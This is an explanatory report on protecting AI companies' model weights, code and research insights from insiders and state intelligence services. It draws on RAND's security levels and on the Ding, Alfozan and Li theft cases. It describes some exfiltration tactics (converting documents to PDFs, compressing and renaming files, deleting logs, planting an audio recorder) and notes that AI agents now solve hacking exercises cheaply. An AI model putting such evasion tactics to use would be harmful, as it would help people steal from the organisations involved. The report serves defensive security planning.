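# AI Lab Security Against State Intelligence Services and Self-Motivated Insiders

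## What AI companies protect and who tries to take it

AI lab security aims to prevent the theft of AI companies' trained models, the code that makes them, and the knowledge of how to make better ones. A thief can copy nearly all of this without removing the original, so the company may never notice. Foreign intelligence services have reasons to take it, and so do some employees, who may want a better job or a company of their own. Controls that stop one kind of thief don't necessarily stop the other. They also cost money and get in researchers' way, so a company has to decide which kind of thief to focus on.

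### What there is to steal

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organization RAND and the source of much of the field's vocabulary, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Someone who steals the weights therefore avoids the much larger cost of training. In the talk *Security* (2025), Thiergart, the co-lead of a task force on lab security, pointed out that a thief can also remove the safety training that the developer added.

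Model weights are large files. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot gives away, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. A 100-megabit home connection could still carry the whole file in about a day and a half. But a transfer that large is easy to see, and a defender can cap it with an egress limit, which is a ceiling on how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text with language models, explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody has stolen more than 10 gigabytes, however they got in. That is less than one percent of Kimi K3's weights.

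Weights mostly sit in data centers, although Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers' laptops sometimes still held copies. Experts disagree about how many people need access to them. RAND argues that most uses of a model don't require anyone to read the full weights, because staff can work through an interface that makes copying hard. Some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) assumed that around 1,000 employees at a leading American company worked with weights in their daily research at the end of 2024. If that is roughly right, far more people worked with weights than the stricter proposals would allow.

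Source code is the software that a company writes to train, test and run its models. It is far smaller than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the 2024 report, gives the example of a custom training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines. At forty characters a line, fifty thousand lines come to two megabytes, which is small enough to email. A limit on outbound data sized to protect weights therefore doesn't protect code. Engineers need code to do their jobs, and they keep it on their own machines as well as in shared repositories.

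Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. Code holds some of them, so the two assets overlap, but insights also live in documents, conversations and people's heads. An insight can be a few lines of pseudocode or a couple of sentences about what worked. The people who need it include researchers looking for improvements and engineers trying to make the model run efficiently, and any of them could carry it out of the building from memory. Dean estimates that a thief would need to move about a kilobyte a month to keep up with a company's most important secrets, against two terabytes a month for its weights. (Dean calls this a difference of around a million times. Those two figures actually give two billion.)

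Algorithmic methods can be valuable despite their small size. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen method can also improve several generations of models, while stolen weights give the thief only one. But a method is worth little without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, so an employee who steals a training recipe needs an employer, investor or buyer to profit from it. Stolen weights take fewer resources to use, though running a very large model still requires substantial hardware.

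### Two kinds of thief

A self-motivated insider is an employee or contractor who takes company secrets on their own initiative, for money, career or a new venture. Their main resource is the access their job gives them, but they also have their own savings and whatever they have learned about the company's monitoring. A purely self-motivated insider works to a fairly short personal timetable, tied to a job offer or startup funding, and plans to leave by resigning. If caught, they could lose their career and perhaps their liberty, so they have good reason to look ordinary. They also have little room to fail, since a company that catches them copying files can end their access the same day.

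A tasked operation is a theft that an intelligence service plans, directs and supports, through people, hacking or both. The goal comes from a government's priorities, and no one taking part has to profit personally. The service brings specialists, money and tools left over from earlier operations, and it can wait. RAND notes that most intrusions by the most capable attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. (One consequence is that counting detected cases will understate this kind of theft.)

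Intelligence officers who work from their own country, under their government's legal protection, hardly need an exit plan. An agent inside the company may need one badly, but the intelligence service can survive losing that agent and try again through another employee or software flaw. The service does have reason to be careful with rare, unreported vulnerabilities, because using one risks exposing it, and it would then stop working against the service's other targets.

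Real cases can mix the two types. A recruited insider is an employee whom a foreign service persuades, pays or pressures to act for it, whatever their original motive. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job. Someone could also copy files for their own startup and only later find that the investor with enough chips is backed by a government. That person is a self-motivated insider when they copy the files, but a foreign service may be involved by the time the files change hands. The company's logs from the day of the theft would look the same either way.

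### RAND's grades of attacker and defense

RAND sorts attackers into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that describes the defense needed against it. For each grade, the figures below describe an operation of roughly comparable strength, but a real attacker need not match them.

| Grade | Typical attacker | Staff | Time | Budget up to | Matching defense |
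|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | 1 person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers seeking easy openings | 1 broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | 10 experienced professionals; insiders have far fewer resources but real access | Several months | $1 million | SL3 |
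| OC4 | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence services | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

The work involved rises from a few person-years for an OC3 hacking team to about a hundred for an OC4 operation and thousands for an OC5 operation. OC4 operations are routine for the top cyber-capable nations, which can run more than 100 a year, according to RAND. OC5 covers only the handful of operations that those nations care about most. The dollar figures probably overstate what an attack costs a state, because a state that has already built its tools pays much less to reuse them than an outsider would pay to start from nothing.

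Ordinary insiders sit at the third grade (OC3), and state services at the fourth and fifth (OC4 and OC5). The third grade reflects how much a defender must invest more than how skilled the attacker is. A researcher may know very little about hacking and still copy files that ten outside professionals can't reach, because the researcher starts with a working password. RAND put insiders and crime syndicates together because robust defense against each takes a comparable level of investment, though it notes that the specific measures only partly overlap. Each grade also includes the capacities of the grades below it, so a state service can use an insider too, and a researcher who copies a file at a service's direction is part of an OC4 or OC5 operation.

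The security levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 has also put in place everything from SL1 and SL2. RAND doesn't include insiders among the threats that SL2 addresses, but calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 addresses them with an insider-threat program, fewer people with access to the weights, and interfaces that resist copying. SL4 and SL5 add isolated systems and specialized hardware. RAND makes more cautious claims about the higher levels. It says an SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of its attackers. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

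In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4 and some well behind. A later rating is close to that guess. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that two people familiar with the matter placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. The rating comes from unnamed people, and a single number can't show how much security varies within a company. If the rating is roughly right, neither company can rely on its defenses against a state service, and their defenses against their own employees are only just reaching the level RAND thinks adequate.

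The scale dates from 2024, and AI has since made some kinds of attack much cheaper. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) revisits a set of hacking exercises that RAND had earlier given to people. The participants had eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025, and almost none of them solved the harder exercises. Anthropic's coding agent, running on models available in April 2026, solved every exercise in under an hour each and for less than $20 in total, using prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking. The targets were passive and no defenders were watching, so the result is weaker evidence about break-ins at a company with an alert security team. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing lone operators who used AI to run state-level hacking campaigns (Riley, 2026, *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level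 hacking campaigns*).

The headcounts and budgets for hacking in RAND's table are therefore probably too high now. AI gives attackers less help in getting legal cover, decades of established access or a trusted colleague inside the company. These advantages also most clearly distinguish a state service, or an insider, from everyone else on the scale.

### Four kinds of control

Data-loss prevention software watches for sensitive files leaving company systems and blocks or reports the transfer. A company labels the files that matter, or describes patterns the software should recognize, and then sets rules for email, web uploads, removable drives, printers, and sometimes the clipboard. Companies often run it alongside a tool that flags people whose behavior suddenly changes, such as someone who starts downloading at night from projects they don't work on.

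Access minimization means giving each person only the files and systems their work needs. It doesn't depend on guessing anyone's motives, because neither an employee nor a foreign service that takes over the employee's account can copy files the account can't open. In October 2026, after an alleged attempt to make a secret recording at OpenAI, researchers called for tighter limits of this sort on AI company employees, according to *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026).

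Compartmentalization divides secret work so that few people, rooms or systems hold all of it. Access minimization limits each employee to what they need, and compartmentalization also changes how the work itself is organized. For example, one team can improve the training data without learning how another team changed the model's design, so a thief on either team gets only a fragment. But AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several areas, and Thiergart argued that the extreme compartmentalization common in US government programs would impose "prohibitive productivity costs" on the industry.

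Counterintelligence is work to detect or stop a foreign intelligence service's attempts to collect secrets, or to mislead the service. It includes studying which services are interested in the company and how they approach its staff. It can also involve traps, such as giving slightly different versions of a document to different people so that the company can trace a leaked copy to its source. Governments used to do this work. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes AI companies recruiting former intelligence staff to do it, and quotes the chief executive of the intelligence firm Strider as saying that big technology companies are now targets "in the same way" as countries.

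### Which thief to build for

These controls draw on the same limited resources, of which skilled staff may be the scarcest. An investigator who spends months tracing a suspected foreign recruiter has less time to review what departing employees downloaded. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), citing the recruitment data firm Revelio Labs, reports that Anthropic had 33 insider-threat openings in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and OpenAI had 22, up from 9. OpenAI advertised for a senior investigator with eight years of experience and a US security clearance, at a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000. A former Secret Service agent cited by Huxiu says the two companies still can't find enough people.

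Strict controls can also exhaust researchers' patience. When RAND's experts debated stricter controls for algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found little disagreement about the facts. Those who wanted strong security generally accepted that it had drawbacks, and those who worried about the drawbacks generally accepted that it was needed. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the disruption in a particular company. That depends partly on the likely attacker. A restriction that would stop an opportunistic employee may barely slow a state service, and an isolated facility built to resist a state is an expensive precaution if the main concern is employees emailing code to themselves.

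If money, staff time and researchers' patience are limited, an AI company has to decide which thief to build its controls for. It could start with ambitious employees, who already have access, or with intelligence services, which have the most resources. It could also start with the asset and work out how anyone could take it.

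## Two cases: Linwei Ding at Google and Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Two American prosecutions illustrate this choice. In each case, officials in Washington treated an engineer at a leading AI company as a national security matter, and a judge later said that prosecutors hadn't supported the claims involving a foreign government.

A jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing Google's trade secrets, and the judge upheld that part of the verdict. Abdulrahman Alfozan, formerly of OpenAI, hasn't stood trial and is presumed innocent. He faces one charge, for secret recording, and prosecutors haven't publicly charged him with acting for a state. Most public information about him comes from prosecutors' filings, so statements about him here are allegations unless marked otherwise.

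### What Ding took

Ding, a Chinese national who also goes by Leon, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Prosecutors said he started stealing three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him, according to Reuters. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* summarizes the trial evidence. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account.

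The pages described hardware and software for training and running large models. They covered the design of Google's Tensor Processing Units (its own AI chips), its systems built on graphics processors, the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer, and a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines. Prosecutors counted 105 of the documents as trade secrets and sorted them into seven categories.

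None of those categories was model weights. Ding took written know-how, much of it about hardware, so he needed backers to use it. Prosecutors argued that the documents would let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer. That would help a new company a lot, but the company would still have to build the supercomputer.

Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) describes how the copying worked, at least in outline. Ding copied internal documents into Apple's Notes app and saved them as PDFs. What left Google was therefore a new file and not the one Google had stored, which may have given monitoring software less to recognize. Whatever Google's systems noticed at the time, they didn't stop him. The copying went on for about eleven months, and Ding kept his network access until late 2023. (The two accounts differ slightly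 on where the PDFs went. Bloomberg Government has them going to his personal computer, while the Department of Justice has them going first to the cloud account and reaching the computer only in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.)

Ding's job gave him the access he needed. His lawyers said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, and they called the company's system of confidentiality labels incoherent. They had a reason to make Google's security look loose, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it. The jury still convicted him. But measures can be legally reasonable and still leave a document open to a very large number of people, and if the lawyers' figure is right, Google had hardly applied access minimization to those files.

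### The Chinese ventures and the discovery

Around June 2022, about a month after the copying began, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own AI company in China and acting as its chief executive, while still on Google's payroll. Bloomberg Government names the company as Shanghai Zhisuan Technologies and dates its founding to 2022. Ding came close to an admission when he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also told them that only ten people in the world could do what he could.

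Ding also told investors about the Chinese government's policies in favor of AI. In late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, one of the programs China runs to draw skilled people into the country and speed up its economic and technological growth. He wrote in his application that he wanted to help bring China's computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". According to the Department of Justice, the trial evidence also showed that he meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government with an AI supercomputer and work with them on custom chips.

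Prosecutors said he tried to hide all this. While he was in China working on the startup, he had a former intern swipe his badge at Google's offices. He also lied to an investigator who asked whether he had Google documents on his personal computer.

Google caught Ding because he had to raise money. In late 2023 it learned that he had given a public presentation to potential investors in China, and it locked him out of its network. An agent who copies files for an intelligence service would not need to give such a presentation.

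### Fourteen guilty verdicts, seven of them overturned

A grand jury indicted Ding for theft of trade secrets in March 2024. In February 2025 prosecutors expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. They relied on the talent-plan application for the espionage counts.

The trial in San Francisco lasted eleven days. Ding's lawyers argued that the documents weren't trade secrets and that prosecutors had failed to show he meant to use them for his company or for China. One of them, Grant Fondo, told the jury that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". The jury deliberated for three hours and found him guilty on all fourteen counts on 29 January 2026. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

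Three weeks after the trial, Ding's lawyers asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to overrule the jury. On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, he acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts but left the theft convictions in place. To acquit after a guilty verdict, a judge has to conclude that no rational jury could have found the charge proved beyond a reasonable doubt. *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026) reported that Chhabria called it "the rare criminal trial" in which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence on one element of the crime.

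To convict Ding of economic espionage, prosecutors had to prove that he intended his conduct to benefit the Chinese government or knew that it would. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Judge Chhabria's reasons. He saw no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in the government. In his view, the evidence "merely suggested" that between September and December 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

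Ding had finished copying from Google's network in April 2023, about five months before that period began. The only copying within the period was the December download, from his own cloud account to his own computer. So on Chhabria's reading, Ding seems to have stolen for himself, and the Chinese government became relevant later, as a possible source of money.

That distinction can seem too fine. A government that pays for a supercomputer normally gets one, and Ding had told Shanghai officials in writing that he wanted to raise China's computing capacity. But applicants for public money will say that sort of thing whether or not they mean it, and prosecutors had to prove his intent beyond a reasonable doubt. The court ruled that they hadn't, but its ruling leaves open whether anyone in the Chinese government would have ended up with the designs if Google had noticed nothing.

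On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). The restitution is less than the lowest base salary OpenAI was offering this year for a senior insider-threat investigator. Each of the seven theft counts carried a maximum of ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

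Ding is appealing his conviction. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The department can impose sanctions without persuading a jury, so the government could keep treating the theft as a foreign-policy matter after losing the espionage case.

### Alfozan before the recorder

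Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. His lawyers say he had lived in the United States for 15 years, studied at MIT and Berkeley, been a permanent resident since 2020, and was due for a citizenship interview in November 2026 (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*).

Prosecutors allege that throughout 2025 and 2026 Alfozan was in frequent contact over WhatsApp with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family. The royal told him about an AI initiative starting in Saudi Arabia and wanted him to join it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). In May 2026 the royal wrote that "Saudi needs you more" than the US did, and Alfozan answered "100", which prosecutors take as agreement. The royal kept asking when he would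 leave OpenAI, and Alfozan said he wouldn't until his stock vested.

Taken alone, this is a job offer, and many engineers stay at a company until their shares vest. The offer is hard to interpret because of who made it. In a monarchy, an AI venture that a royal promotes could be a private business, a state project or a mix of both, and prosecutors haven't said publicly which they think this one is.

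By mid-September Alfozan had bought one-way tickets to Riyadh for himself, his wife and their newborn son, leaving on 12 October. His lawyers say the couple planned to spend his roughly two-month paternity leave there, and that he bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging. Investigators found a note titled "Riyadh tasks", which he had last edited on 13 September. The tasks included finding an apartment, finding his wife a job and getting his son a Saudi passport.

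An apartment and a job suggest a longer stay than two months. On the other hand, someone about to leave the United States for good has no obvious need for a citizenship interview there. The interview would have fallen in the middle of his leave, so he must have meant to fly back for it, reschedule it, or skip it. The early purchase helps the defense on one point, because it shows that he didn't book the trip in a panic after OpenAI found the recorder.

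According to the complaint, Alfozan also used an internal productivity tool to search repeatedly for OpenAI's building addresses and for its meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. Employees look up meeting rooms every day, so a security team could not practically investigate every such search. More unusually, according to the complaint, cameras recorded him near one executive conference room about half a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to enter it or join the meetings there.

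Prosecutors allege that Alfozan also prepared outside the office, using his wife's account with an AI chatbot to research how to build a continuous audio recorder and encrypt what it stored, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

### The recorder and the arrest

On 30 September OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in that conference room. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. OpenAI worked out that it had been there since about 28 September, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and commercial deals, and to brief government officials.

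A recorder in that room would collect secrets without anyone opening a document or sending anything over the company network, so neither file access limits nor data-loss prevention software would stop it.

The room had no camera when the device was placed there. OpenAI installed one after the device was found, and it filmed Alfozan coming in and checking behind the television. The Jerusalem Post dates this to 5 October. Before his arrest, he also left a bag unattended in another room of the building. It held his wallet, his identification and a second recorder, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

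OpenAI said it had used its own AI models to understand the device and trace where it came from. It fired Alfozan and referred the matter to the FBI, whose agents arrested him on 9 October. The company said it had "no indications" at that time that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That is reassuring about weights and code, but the statement didn't mention internal documents or conversations in meetings, and a thief with a recorder would be after the conversations.

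Prosecutors charged him with one crime, using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They didn't say in the complaint why he might have wanted the recordings. Senior officials went further than the charge. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, linked the case to winning a global race for superintelligence and promised to protect American intellectual property "from foreign threats". FBI Director Kash Patel called protecting such technology one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities.

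### Detention and release

Alfozan's wife and son left the country the day after his arrest. Prosecutors say a Saudi military official booked and paid for their flight, which left earlier than the one Alfozan had booked. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles then wrote to the court offering to cover his entire bond.

At the detention hearing on 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse asked whether that offer would hold even if he set the bond at $10 million, and said it looked like "a blank check". Alfozan's lawyers offered almost everything he owned, about $1 million in an American investment account. Tse wondered whether the Saudi government would repay Alfozan if he fled. He found a significant risk that Alfozan wouldn't return to court, and kept him in jail.

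In the memo they filed for that hearing, prosecutors wrote that his conduct was criminal whether he wanted to improve "his own business prospects", help a foreign government, "or both", according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They added that their investigation might lead to more serious charges.

A month later it hadn't produced any. In a new request for release, the defense wrote that prosecutors had admitted to finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the request wrongly assumed they had finished investigating. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting, describes both arguments. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi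 government* (Moon, 2026) reports that prosecutors have also alleged that Alfozan uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones. If true, the case would involve documents as well as conversations. That would not necessarily contradict OpenAI's October statement, since a confidential file can be something other than weights, code or customer data.

On 24 November Tse changed his mind and agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. Alfozan had to put up half, and three longtime friends guaranteed the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. Tse reasoned that a case limited to intercepting conversations didn't justify jail before trial. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, adding that the government "doesn't have that".

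Tse was ruling on whether to detain Alfozan before trial, based on the evidence he had that day, not on Alfozan's guilt or what investigators might still find. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026). KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that prosecutors have since asked a judge to send Alfozan back to jail, citing his extensive ties to Saudi Arabia.

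### Private ambition or a state

Prosecutors have not publicly said in either case that a foreign intelligence service gave instructions to copy or record anything. All the evidence of state involvement in these lists is therefore indirect.

For Ding, these facts suggest private ambition:

- He founded a company, ran it himself and tried to raise money for it. This is the strongest evidence, because it explains nearly everything else he did.
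- He finished copying from Google's network months before the period in which the judge saw any plan to earn money from the Chinese government.
- He pitched investors in public, at great risk to himself.
- The judge saw no sign that his colleagues in China had government ties.

These suggest a state:

- He applied to a government talent plan and promised to strengthen China's computing infrastructure. A founder who only wanted the money might have written the same application.
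- He planned to work with two state-controlled entities on a supercomputer and custom chips. They look more like prospective customers than like anyone directing the theft.
- The State Department sanctioned his business network, although that is evidence of the US government's view of Ding more than of his own intentions.

For Alfozan, if the allegations are true, these facts suggest private ambition:

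- He told the royal that he would stay at OpenAI until his stock vested. An intelligence service would probably have wanted him to stay too, but the reason he gave was money.
- He had a job offer from a new AI venture, where inside knowledge of OpenAI's plans could have made him more valuable.
- He left a recorder in a bag with his own identification. It's hard to imagine a trained officer approving of that, though services do use untrained people.

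These suggest a state:

- He was in touch with the royal for well over a year, and as late as 5 October, the date The Jerusalem Post gives for the film of him checking behind the television.
- A Saudi military official paid for his family's flight, and the consulate offered to pay any bond. Governments do help citizens who get arrested abroad, and all of this help came after the arrest. But an offer with no upper limit is unusual enough that the judge remarked on it.
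- The room he allegedly bugged was one where OpenAI briefed government officials. A foreign service would want to hear those meetings, and so might a competitor.

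## The view that ambitious employees should come first

Ding worked for Google when he copied its documents, and Alfozan worked for OpenAI when he allegedly hid his recorder. Some would say these cases show that an AI company should first limit what its own staff can take, and plan for intelligence services after that. Staff already have passwords and badges.

### The case for starting with employees

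The public record is a handful of lawsuits, prosecutions and news reports, which is a long way from a count. But employees dominate it. Several of the cases come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The law firm blog posts collected as Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describe eight xAI engineers and executives who allegedly left for OpenAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025. xAI accused several of them of taking something with them. One engineer allegedly used Apple's AirDrop to copy source code to his own device, the day after he accepted OpenAI's offer and about a month before he started there, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026). Another allegedly tried to get at xAI's information and failed. OpenAI has had trouble with its own staff too. It parted ways with three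 researchers who, it said, broke its rules for handling sensitive information, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). (Breaking those rules could mean carelessness as easily as theft.)

In at least one clear exception, an outside hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

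The case also rests on what a company can realistically achieve. The leading companies are only now reaching SL3, RAND's level for ordinary insiders, and in 2024 RAND thought no company could yet reach SL5. A company that aims straight for SL5 could spend years on isolated facilities and special hardware and still fail to keep out the intelligence service it was worried about. Finishing SL3 first would protect it against its own employees in the meantime, and the work would still count toward SL5 because the levels are cumulative.

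The argument that a state will get in anyway is weaker than it looks when applied to the middle of RAND's scale. Even if no company can stop a state's top-priority operations, the same states run many more routine ones at OC4, which RAND never said were unstoppable. The argument therefore supports postponing SL5, but it is a much weaker reason to ignore states altogether.

Finally, supporters of this view can point out that the controls are ready to use. A company doesn't have to invent anything to remove someone's permission to open a folder, or to check what a departing engineer copied last week. The controls do cost more the longer a company waits to adopt them, and OpenAI seems to be an example.

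### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

The alleged theft that best fits this view involves an engineer and a rival company, with no visible role for a state. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against the engineer, Xuechen Li, gives the company's side. Li joined in February 2024 as one of roughly the first twenty engineers. He helped train Grok, xAI's chatbot, and had access to components across all of the company's technology.

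In July 2025 Li collected about $7 million from selling xAI shares. According to xAI, the last of the money arrived on 25 July, and on the same day he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage. He allegedly renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days later. He had already accepted a job at OpenAI, starting on 19 August. On 1 August, his last day at xAI, he signed a certificate saying he had returned everything.

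xAI discovered the upload on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from software meant to detect and prevent this kind of copying. That was seventeen days after the upload and ten days after Li had left. xAI says he then admitted taking the files, in a handwritten statement and in meetings with his lawyer present. He also agreed to let investigators search his accounts, but the passwords he handed over didn't include the one for the account that mattered most. He had changed it on the day xAI sent its demand letter. A week later, his lawyer said he didn't remember the new one.

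xAI wrote that "foreign entities" could use the data, and it noted that Li is a Chinese national. But it described no contact between him and any government, and the beneficiary it had in mind was OpenAI. If xAI's account is right, Li is a self-motivated insider of the plainest kind.

On 2 September, five days after xAI sued, Judge Rita Lin signed the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). (The word "proposed" is left over from the draft.) Li had to give up his personal devices and accounts for up to fourteen days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's files. He also couldn't do generative AI work for OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed that the files were gone. By then he faced a criminal investigation, and his lawyer worried that complying with parts of the order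 could incriminate him, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The judge let him list the parts he refused to follow on those grounds and asked both sides to argue whether she should order him to comply anyway.

OpenAI withdrew its job offer to Li. xAI also sued OpenAI, but Judge Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 and dismissed the amended version for good on 15 June, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). She found that xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced Li to hand over secrets, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have disclosed any. xAI had pointed to the questions OpenAI asked Li about his past projects, but the judge considered these a "routine" part of hiring, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code,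 Ex-Staff* reported. The ruling didn't decide xAI's separate claims against Li.

xAI's early win had also hurt its later case. As Beck Reed Riden point out, the order that kept Li out of OpenAI made it very hard to argue that OpenAI had used anything he took, since he never worked there. Even if he had, xAI would have struggled to prove that some stolen code had shaped a model whose own developers can't fully explain how it works. A company in xAI's position therefore has much more to gain from stopping the upload, or catching it within days, than from suing whoever ends up with the files.

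### Limiting what each employee can open

Access minimization takes effect before anyone resigns, and usually before anyone has thought of stealing. The company first lists its code, documents and weights, records who can open each of them, and compares that with who has used them recently. Most large organizations find that many people can open things they haven't touched in months. Removing those permissions is the least disruptive step, because nobody was using them.

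The company can then divide its code. Many software companies keep most of their code in a single repository so that engineers can reuse each other's work and change several projects at once. The company can instead give each sensitive project its own repository and member list, and leave common tools where everyone can reach them. An engineer who needs something from a closed repository asks its owner. But training code has many connections between projects, so a careless split breaks things that used to work.

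Time limits address the gradual buildup of access. People keep their old permissions when they change teams, so the longest-serving employees can end up with access to nearly everything. Under a time-limited system, an engineer requests access for a particular job, gets it for a few hours or days, and then loses it automatically. Each request also leaves a record of the reason for it, which an investigator can compare with what the engineer then did.

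A company can require two people to copy or move model weights. One employee requests the transfer and says where the files are going, and a second, ideally from a different team, must check and approve the request before the system carries it out. A thief then needs an accomplice or a convincing excuse. This works only if the second person reads the requests and no administrator can quietly switch the rule off. Requests must also be rare, because an approver who sees two hundred a day will start approving them without checking.

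These limits would have helped some companies in the known cases more than others. If Ding's lawyers were right about how many people could open the documents he copied, Google could have greatly reduced that number without slowing anyone down. But Li was an early engineer at a young company, and his job covered most of its technology, so strictly limiting him to what he needed might have left him with nearly the same access. Access minimization protects least against the people who do the widest range of work, who can be almost everyone at a startup.

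### OpenAI's shared repository

OpenAI shows what happens when a company puts this work off. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that it had stored most of its code in a single repository (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026), so anyone with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, where some employees thought a determined thief could find crucial information.

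OpenAI employees began raising concerns about security before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and took them to top executives and the board. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. The employees also worried about foreign governments, which is odd for the view that employees should come first. They argued that controls were so lax that outsiders of all kinds could get at the company's technology with relative ease.

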